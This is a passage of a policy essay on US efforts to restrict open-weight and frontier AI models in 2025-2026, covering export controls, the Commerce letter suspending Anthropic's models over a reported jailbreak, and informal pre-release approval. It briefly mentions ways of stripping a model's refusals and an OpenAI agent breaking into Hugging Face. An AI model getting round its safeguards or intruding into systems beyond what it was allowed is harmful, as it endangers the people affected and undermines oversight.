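Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill on 29 January 2025, two weeks after the Diffusion Rule appeared. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, and American technology shares had fallen sharply. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, published by the senator's office, presented the bill as a way to cut China off "from American ingenuity" and stop subsidising its innovation.

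The US Senate bill *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would have banned the import of AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. TechInformed (2025) reported that the ban would prohibit Americans from downloading models such as R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill's text is less clear, because it never mentions downloading and does not define "importation".

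If a student in Ohio downloads R1 from a server in Virginia, the student might be importing a Chinese model, or the only importer might be the person who first copied the file to Virginia. The bill gave the Commerce Department 90 days to write regulations, so officials could have settled the question without another vote in Congress.

If the download did count as an import, the student would risk prison only for breaking the ban wilfully, which usually means knowing that the act was unlawful. A civil penalty would not require wilfulness. Under the export law from which the bill borrowed its penalties, it could reach the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. Prosecutors might also accuse the hosting site of aiding and abetting. A student who had downloaded R1 before the ban began could apparently keep it, because the clause banned importing, not possession.

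TechInformed also mentioned fines of $100 million for companies. In the bill, that figure applies to a separate offence of conducting AI research with Chinese universities and companies.

The policy researchers Gupta and Reddie (2025) pointed out in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill's definition of AI covered nearly all software. Even PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building AI models, contains code from Chinese engineers, so American companies would have struggled to prove that they were importing nothing Chinese. Gupta and Reddie thought an American researcher who posted code publicly could break the bill's ban on exports to China if a Chinese company downloaded the code, despite the protection for fundamental research that President Reagan set out in 1985. They also doubted that the government had enough staff to enforce the bill.

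A sudden shock prompted this bill, and no narrow rule on open-weight models had led to it. This supports the argument that legislators may turn to a harsh measure in a crisis whether or not a mild one exists. But harsh bills can also stall, and PolicySoup's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* still listed this one as in committee in July 2026.

### How a release ban spreads

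A ban on publishing a model's weights is hard to enforce because every copy is as good as the original. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Suppose 10,000 people download it before officials order its removal. Even if the police found and deleted 99% of the copies, 100 would remain, and anyone who had one could send it to somebody else in a little over two hours on a fast connection. Unlike seized rifles, the deleted copies would be replaced within days.

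A ban works reasonably well against a company with offices in the United States, because the government can fine it, but does little against an anonymous uploader or a foreign laboratory. Officials who want to stop those releases must turn to the sites that host the files. Sites can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Sites would also have to decide what to do about altered versions. By August 2025 developers had shared over 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

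Even if American sites complied, users could still turn to foreign sites and file-sharing networks. The government would then have to penalise downloading itself, which would require finding out what people keep on their own computers. A ban aimed only at foreign users would require identity checks on everyone. An article in Just Security predicts that people will get around such controls on open-weight models, and recommends choosing a suitable form of release for each model instead of trying to keep particular people from accessing public files.

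The government could also restrict models through cloud companies, since most people would have to rent the chips to run a large one. A trillion-weight model needs about a terabyte of fast memory, or 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. But a cloud company can't enforce a ban on a particular model without checking what its customers run, and many smaller models need only a personal computer. The last point of control is the chips themselves, which the government can count and nobody can copy, but controls on them also affect people who have no interest in the banned model.

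| Who must obey | Example, 2022 to 2026 | What gets past the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Licensing before release, an option NTIA described | Releases from abroad or by anonymous uploaders |
| Hosting sites | Orders to remove weights, another NTIA option | Foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
| Downloaders | Hawley's import ban, on one interpretation | Private copying |
| Cloud companies | Diffusion Rule guidance to question some foreign customers | Models that run on people's own machines |
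| Chip sellers | Export controls since October 2022 | Chips already sold, smuggled or made in China |

Each time people get around a restriction, officials have a reason to regulate the next point of control. This is the "enforcement need" slippery slope that Volokh illustrated with red-light cameras, and it seems the most likely way for a narrow rule on open weights to expand. By September 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to an article in Lawfare.

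Officials can also stop partway and accept gaps in a restriction, as they did in the 1990s when they never required licences for printed encryption code. A restriction with gaps may still be useful, because removing a dangerous model from the best-known sites would stop some careless or unskilled people from getting it, even if a determined attacker could find a copy. Lawmakers who set that modest goal from the start would have less reason to treat every surviving copy as proof that they need a broader law. After a serious attack with a banned model, though, few of them might want to defend a rule they knew would not remove every copy.

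### What export controls can reach

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the lawyer Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". The Diffusion Rule and the plans of September 2026 give some idea of where those chokepoints might be.

While a model's weights are secret, the US government can require a licence to send them abroad. The Diffusion Rule even covered closed weights that foreign companies had trained on chips made with American technology. Once weights are published, the main export regulations generally no longer apply, and changing that would achieve little because foreigners would already have the file.

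Chips are a better target for controls, but restricting them affects the next model more than the current one. A laboratory that can't buy enough chips will train weaker models or publish them later, but people who have already downloaded its last model can keep using it. Chip controls also become less effective as rivals make their own chips. Gupta and Reddie reported in early 2025 that DeepSeek had tested a Huawei chip with about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100.

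The Diffusion Rule also warned cloud companies that if they trained a large model for a customer whose parent company was in a country where exports of the weights required a licence, they might be helping the customer export them illegally. They were supposed to ask such customers about their plans. This was much less demanding than inspecting what every customer runs, because it covered only a few very large training jobs.

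The government can also target a particular company. According to Lawfare, officials were considering adding the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. A listing could make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but it would not by itself stop Americans from downloading Moonshot's models. Export rules cover what leaves the country or goes to foreigners, so the government would need an import ban like Hawley's or a rule for hosting companies to stop those downloads.

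### A gap of a few months

Open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months, according to *Beyond the Binary*. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Companies finish closed models some time before releasing them, so the government may get more warning if it can test those models early.

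A few months is little time to make policy. The Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to comply, and Hawley's import ban would have started six months after enactment. A rule written in response to a new closed model could therefore take effect after an open-weight model had caught up. To act in time, officials would need tests and legal powers in place beforehand, and people who fear a slippery slope would object most to that.

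More importantly, most capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes. If Congress had banned all American open-weight releases on 1 December 2026, an attacker could still have downloaded a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 or GLM 5.3. Law-abiding users would have had to pay for a closed model or use a Chinese open-weight one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites government tests in which DeepSeek's models were much easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards.

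An American rule could still help if an American company were about to publish a model more dangerous than anything already available. A licence limited to such cases would exempt any American model no better than Kimi K3 at the dangerous tasks. Like the Diffusion Rule, it would use the best published model as a benchmark, so it would cover fewer American models as foreign models improved.

A ban on importing Chinese models could protect American companies from insecure code or hidden flaws in those models, but it would not stop a criminal in another country from using them against an American hospital. Congress could also warn people about Chinese models without banning them. A bill advancing in September 2026 would publicise their risks and promote American models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

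American controls on closed models can also make open-weight ones more attractive. The day after the export order of June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised that anyone in any country could use it, according to Lawfare. The release shows what a foreign competitor can offer when Washington makes an American product unavailable, but not that many customers switched.

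All this would change if China restricted its own releases. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and cooperation, but also for secure and controllable AI. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. NTIA had already advised that restrictions on weights would depend heavily on agreement with other countries. If China and the United States both required testing before release, each country's rule would achieve much more than it could alone.

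### What the two sides want

People who want strict limits point first to how easily users can remove a model's safeguards. When a model is about to refuse a request, the numbers it computes internally shift in much the same direction whatever the subject. Someone with the weights can cancel that shift, and the model then tends to answer. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by Thinking Machines Lab, describes this research and therefore advises developers not to count refusals as a lasting safeguard. The lab publishes open-weight models itself.

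The abilities that those safeguards are meant to restrict have also grown. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Defenders could use an open-weight equivalent to find and fix the same flaws, but many organisations are slow to install fixes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that wide access would help defenders more than attackers, according to SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release*.

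Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open weights models". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Beyond the Binary*, a report that favours a tiered approach, would likewise base each release's openness on evidence of safety. Transformer's article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for more advanced models.

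By contrast, the AI Frontiers essay opposes most restrictions on open-weight models. Its author feared that bills before Congress would make it a crime to upload or even download some of these models. The essay argues that licensing and liability rules also favour closed models, because a company that keeps its weights can watch how people use them and prove that it complied. If only closed models may reach the frontier, everyone else will have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies. The author would therefore permit open models by default and restrict one only when there is strong evidence of a danger that no less burdensome measure can reduce.

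When the essay appeared in August 2025, it could plausibly argue that even the best models gave criminals very little help. Mythos has made that claim hard to defend for hacking. The concern about dependence on a few companies has held up better, since closed models still outperform open-weight ones.

The two sides disagree less than they may appear to. The AI Frontiers article would accept independent tests before release, with the results sent to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a "terrible idea" but sees no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es, would let the government block a release only if there were extraordinary evidence and other safeguards could not prevent a serious danger in time.

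Proposals for testing models differ most over what should happen when a model fails. If the developer only has to publish the results, it may release the model anyway. If the model must pass before release, the tests amount to a licence, and whoever sets the pass mark decides which models people may publish. A law could start by requiring only publication of the results and add a pass mark later by changing a single clause, so the slippery-slope risk depends partly on who has the power to change it.

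### Releasing a model in stages

Thinking Machines proposes that developers widen access to a model in stages. A developer would first give a small group access through an API, then open the service to the public while watching for misuse. Customers could also fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The developer would publish the weights only if the evidence from each stage supported going further. Thinking Machines' founder, Mira Murati, was at OpenAI in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

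Early access would give defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tool. Hosted fine-tuning would let defenders adapt the model to their own systems, and the company could still close an account.

Thinking Machines tested its open-weight model, Inkling, before publishing it in July 2026. Its staff checked the model for dangerous knowledge and skills, and four outside organisations looked for problems such as help with weapons and attempts to deceive people. The company also trained versions of Inkling to stop refusing harmful requests. These versions did no better on the weapons and hacking tests than open-weight models already available for download, so the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add much risk.

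This test was sensible for a model behind the frontier, but it would help less with a model ahead of every other open one. Thinking Machines hasn't yet specified what evidence should move a model to the next stage or hold it back. And if the stages take six months but a Chinese rival publishes an equally capable model after three, defenders get only half the planned head start.

Companies can stage their releases voluntarily without a new law. If the government made the stages compulsory and required official approval for the last one, that approval would be a release licence.

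### A bargain over antitrust

The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, has proposed an incentive for American companies to publish more open-weight models. Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they work together on security threats, including the theft and copying of their models. Under the proposal, companies that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk tests.

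The institute thinks many developers choose Chinese models because American companies release theirs irregularly, so developers can't plan around the next one. A regular release schedule would address that, and competition between hosting firms would keep prices low.

A failed test would stop a scheduled release but would not make publication illegal for companies outside the safe harbour, so the proposal is less likely than a licence to grow into general control over publishing. It would also do less to reduce danger, because a company could decline the safe harbour and publish a risky model anyway, and Chinese laboratories would be unaffected. If no large company could do without the antitrust protection, however, its conditions would start to work like a licence.

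### Leaving out dangerous training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain documents from its training data. Thinking Machines calls this an open research question.

Hacking may be a hard case, because it draws on skills that a useful model needs anyway. A model that is very good at ordinary programming can probably work out a lot about breaking into computers by itself.

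Removing dangerous material from training data may be more promising in biology. Thinking Machines argues that much of the dangerous knowledge there consists of laboratory findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, that a model learns from particular documents and can't easily deduce. It cites early experiments in which models trained without such documents did worse on tests of harmful abilities but kept their other skills. More capable models might still work out the missing facts, and someone with the right documents could try to train the knowledge back in.

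This safeguard stays with the model when people copy it, unlike API monitoring. It requires no checks on downloads or customers, and developers can adopt it without waiting for a law.

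## The 2026 export order and informal approval of new models

Few of the measures proposed against open-weight models took effect, and none took a model away from its users. In June 2026 the federal government cut users off from two closed models that ran on their developer's servers. Congress had passed no licensing law, and the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export statute. Two weeks later, a second company held back a new model at the government's request.

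### From Mythos to the shutdown

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so skilled at hacking that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Some officials began discussing checks on such models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration might require advanced models, like medicines, to be "proven safe" first. Castro recounts in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon softened this position.

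President Trump's executive order of 2 June gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, and only if the developer agrees. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of hacking ability.

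The order's promise that it authorises no licensing requirement covers only "this section" in the Federal Register text, meaning the part about voluntary testing. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already hold, and another gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Commerce could therefore restrict a model under an older law ten days later without breaching the order, though a company that had read the promise would probably not have expected this.

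On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. It had the same underlying abilities as the company's restricted model, Mythos 5, but more filters to block dangerous requests. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent weeks looking for ways round those filters, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cited a person close to the company as saying the government had approved the release.

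The approval lasted three days. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers, reportedly told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

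At 5:21 that afternoon, Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. The requirement covered users such as a bank in Paris or a student in Ohio on a visa, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

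Lutnick relaxed the rule in two steps. On 26 June he sent a letter exempting more than 100 American companies and government agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter covered Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, he lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

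Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to assign teams of its own staff to that work. It also promised to develop, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is and a shared plan for responding to one.

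### Whether an answer counts as an export

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract. The question goes to a server in the United States, which sends back an answer. The model stays on the server, and the lawyer sees none of its weights or code. To justify the letter, Commerce had to treat this exchange as an export of the model.

The export rules cover two kinds of transaction that might apply: an export, which is sending an item out of the country, and a deemed export, which is "releasing" technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting people use a model is a release. In 2016, Commerce's export bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology.

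In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had also advised that a foreigner who uses software on a remote server receives no export, provided no technology or source code is transferred. The whole cloud industry relied on those opinions, and they were still on the bureau's website when Commerce sent the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote use. The bill suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked that power, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

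The rules on ordinary software offer a close comparison. Programmers write source code, and a computer translates it into object code, which the computer can run but people can barely follow. Under the deemed-export rule, an American company may need a licence to show a foreign employee its source code. The rule doesn't cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it. Fable's users don't even get object code, because the program stays on Anthropic's computers.

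The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the first model's ability without copying its weights. Anthropic had itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories did this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, the government could argue that giving foreigners the answers amounts to giving them the technology.

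This argument supports a new rule better than it supports the letter. The object-code exclusion already allows some risk that someone will laboriously reconstruct what the rules protect. Distillation may be easier, and there is real evidence that companies do it, but the lawyer in Toronto can't distil a model with twenty questions a day. A rule against very large volumes of queries, or against customers linked to a rival laboratory, would address the danger and leave nearly every foreign user alone.

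The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another way the export rules might apply. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, which can include equipment for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote working attack code for someone in Moscow, the answer might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would plainly have released it. But the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular kinds of answer. On this theory, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

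The export rules apply most easily to model weights, because anyone who holds the weights has the technology. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would have restricted only some of Anthropic's staff, possibly including the people best able to fix the fault.

### The other gaps in the order

Even if using a model is an export, the letter was much broader than the rule it cited. That rule lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that he feared the models would reach such users, and Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported hacking abilities gave him some basis for this fear. But they know of no earlier case in which Commerce used the rule against all foreigners worldwide.

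A defender of the letter could reply that a rule limited to the listed countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agency might open an account through a front company in Singapore, much as Chinese firms had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. But if that risk justifies a worldwide ban, the rule's list of countries has no effect, because almost any useful product could be diverted through an intermediary.

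Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the steps the statute requires, including consulting other agencies and notifying the public, before treating the models as an emerging technology. The department might answer that interim controls are useful because it can impose them before those steps.

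Another agency's powers might have been broader, but they also had gaps. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them bars controls on "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify. An existing emergency order on communications technology was written to keep foreign products out of the country, so it is a poor basis for an export ban.

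The administration had itself removed the most obvious legal basis for controlling models when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later, it wanted to control models that no longer had a category on the export control list. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could still create a category by publishing a control with technical criteria, so that every developer would know whether its models were covered.

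Some lawyers thought the letter might have a legal basis. Rozenshtein called the authority "plausible" on 15 June, before the text became public. The Harvard essay, written after Bloomberg published the letter, called the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's judgement deserves more weight because its author could check which provisions Commerce had cited and how far the letter went beyond them.

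### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, which builds software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company had staff in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute and that the protection for informational materials covered the models.

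Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the suit. *The Progressive* had likewise won back the right to publish without a ruling on the born-classified rule, and Bernstein never got a lasting decision on encryption. In all three disputes, the government backed down before a higher court could rule on the power it claimed, so it kept that power.

Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, argued in comments reported in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI faces the same threat until policymakers write clear rules. A later customer would have to sue and obtain an order within days to get a ruling while a restriction was still in force. Developers are better placed to sue, but they have more to lose. In June Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not have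 welcomed a long fight over whether Washington could shut off its products.

### GPT-5.6 waits for approval

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos, OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6. The company had planned to let anyone use it immediately, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised to work with the government towards general release. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light".

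OpenAI received no public order and lost only about 12 days. The June executive order did not oblige it to agree. But Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks when OpenAI announced its plan, and OpenAI's managers could reasonably expect a similar letter if they refused. This was de facto licensing, because a company finished a product, asked whether it could release it, and waited for an answer.

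OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate. It called the limited preview a short-term step and wanted a "repeatable process" for later models. Such a process would be worth a short delay to a company that releases several models a year. OpenAI may also have shared the government's worry about hacking. We can't tell how much these motives mattered compared with fear of a letter, and a company that feared one would have little reason to admit it.

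### The unpublished framework

By early August, officials had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then showed the final version to invited companies but did not let them photograph or scan it, so some of the people expected to follow it had to rely on memory.

The June order let officials classify the tests they would use, and there are good reasons to do so. Developers could learn from a published test of hacking ability how to pass it without making their models safer, and foreign spies could learn what the government worries about most. These reasons don't explain why the White House chose not to release the framework itself, which is not classified, according to The Next Web.

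The known details come from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The review can last 30 days, during which the models stay in secure environments with detailed records of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release.

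If a developer submits a model late in development, officials can test something close to what the public will use. But by the time they raise any objections, the company may already have booked computers, trained sales staff and told customers when to expect the model, so it has a strong reason to accept whatever conditions officials suggest.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once released. This is good evidence against the fear that a review of closed models would immediately spread to open ones. The exclusion also creates the loophole described earlier, since a developer could avoid review by publishing a model's weights.

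A small company may not know whether its next model is covered, who could tell it, or which "trusted partners" would get the model first. One person told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling developers they will know a frontier model when they make one (*Scoop*, 9 September 2026). The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents, although an OpenAI agent had by then broken into the AI hosting company Hugging Face.

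### The September accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary safety accord with Trump on 29 September. Vice President JD Vance presented it as proof that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

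The accord had no dates until 3 December, when an administration task force met the companies and agreed on the year-end deadline for hiring auditors. Each company must also set up an internal safety team by then. Stan reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and that the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

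The accord does not make a passed audit a condition of release, so it is much weaker than a licence. If Congress or the White House later made the audits compulsory and banned the release of models that failed, the same auditors would decide which models could be released. Companies would already be paying the auditors, which would remove one practical objection to the change.

### The security reasons

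David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the June letter. He said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that a jailbreak could turn Fable into something like a working cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used the export rules only after the company refused.

Anthropic described the same jailbreak very differently. It understood the technique as asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it saw had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick in support of the company, asking for the restrictions to end.

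Both descriptions could be partly true, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The jailbreak's scope is the key issue. A narrow jailbreak gets some forbidden help in particular circumstances, while a universal one unlocks most of what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, but said nobody had yet. The government has not published test results that would let outsiders judge how far this one extended.

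According to Semafor, officials also feared that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. If that is right, the company had no chance to answer this concern.

The argument for acting first is much like Judge Warren's in the hydrogen bomb case. The government can restore a hosted model within days, but it can't undo an attack on a hospital or recover secrets that spies have stolen. If even a few people had a serious jailbreak, an 18-day outage might be a small harm by comparison. In the essay *The Anthropic episode*, the French law professor Christakis accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and warns Europeans against treating it as a deliberate attack on them.

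That argument needs a threshold, however. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that every AI model, like all software, has vulnerabilities that need patching. If one narrow jailbreak is enough to justify switching off a model, officials could do so to almost any model at any time, and choose which ones to leave running.

### The Pentagon dispute

Critics suspected that the choice of Anthropic was political, because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the models. The company dropped most of its limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

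The details come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to force it to provide its models without limits. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential.

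Anthropic refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. The official justification for the government's three actions was a four-page memorandum, which officials finished after taking two of them. Officials had argued that Anthropic could access its models after the Pentagon installed them, but conceded in court that it could not. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's. Their only remaining argument was that they could not trust a company that criticised them in the press.

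Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers and rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional claims, but she wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. The government was likely to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

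Her decision concerned the Pentagon and does not show that Commerce also retaliated, but there is some evidence that it did. Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order as a vindication, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and in mid-June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Officials had also invented a security reason in February, which gave people grounds to doubt the one behind the export order.

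There is also substantial evidence that the government was not singling out Anthropic. The warning came from Amazon, which stands to gain when Anthropic does well. The government had reportedly approved Fable only days before, which it would have been unlikely to do if it meant to ruin the company. On 26 June it also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to hold back GPT-5.6. That request was gentler than the letter, but it fits a concern about hacking better than a grudge against one company.

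The treatment of OpenAI therefore weakens the charge of retaliation but strengthens the charge that the government was taking control of releases in general, though critics often make the two together. If officials acted on a real concern about powerful models, they have a reason to treat every developer with equally powerful models the same way.

### What the critics fear from secrecy

The Center for American Progress, which usually supports regulation, and the Cato Institute, which usually opposes it, both think informal approval gives the White House a licensing system without the protections that normally come with one. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

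It warns about what a president could later do with the arrangement. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. They could also delay one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or approve a model only if it gave the political answers they liked. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened, but we would not expect much if the conditions are secret and the companies are afraid to complain.

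Cato concludes that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic's case doesn't quite fit, since it had let the government test Fable before release. The problem there was that informal approval gave the company no protection, because one official could approve a model and another could forbid it days later. If Anthropic had held a formal licence, the government would at least have had to revoke it, normally with reasons and a chance to appeal.

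Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, had argued against a pre-approval law in May, warning that once release depends on permission, technical decisions become political. He said the Pentagon dispute would have looked very different if the government could also have held up all of Anthropic's commercial models. A month later, the government stopped the company's two best models worldwide without such a law.

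### How far the power grew

To count the episode as a slippery slope, we have to identify the narrow rule that began it. Commerce used a 2018 statute to send its letter and could have done so if Trump had never signed the June executive order. That makes the order a weak candidate, though an obvious one, since critics contrast its promise with the letter that followed.

The older practice of sending is-informed letters fits the theory better. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making machines to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. By June 2026 it was using one to stop every foreigner in the world from using an online service. Officials made this change without a vote, by interpreting words such as "release" and "export" more broadly than before,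 which is the risk Schauer saw in imprecise language.

The letter then affected companies that never received one. The steps that followed relied on much weaker forms of pressure.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What backed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order offering early tests | Nothing, since taking part is voluntary |
| 12 June | Letter restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Criminal and civil penalties |
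| 26 June | OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 | A request from the government |
| Early August | Framework for tests before release | The companies' agreement |
| 29 September | Accord on controls and audits | A signed promise |
| 3 December | Deadlines for hiring auditors | A date, with no penalty |

Only the letter of 12 June had clear legal force, and it lasted 18 days. The government's later requests were formally weaker, but they may have worked because the letter had shown companies that a competitor's products could disappear overnight. None of the mechanisms described earlier works this way. Most of them depend on a later vote or ruling, whereas here officials could extend the practice to another company by telephoning it.

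The order's short life is still evidence against a steady slide toward greater government power. Pressure from customers, security experts and legislators, and the administration's wish to stay ahead of China, ended the restriction in less than three weeks. By comparison, the encryption controls took 23 years to loosen, and the limits on unclassified research lasted three years. The review window had also shrunk from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed the June order.

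But when Lutnick lifted the restriction, he did not concede that remote use falls outside the export rules, and Anthropic's promise to submit future models, which the letter had prompted, remained in place. The government had given up the restriction for the moment but kept most of what it wanted from it. A fair test would track the next ten or twenty frontier models and record how many were held back before release, for how long and on what conditions. The framework's secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to do.

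### A licensing law, or the lack of one

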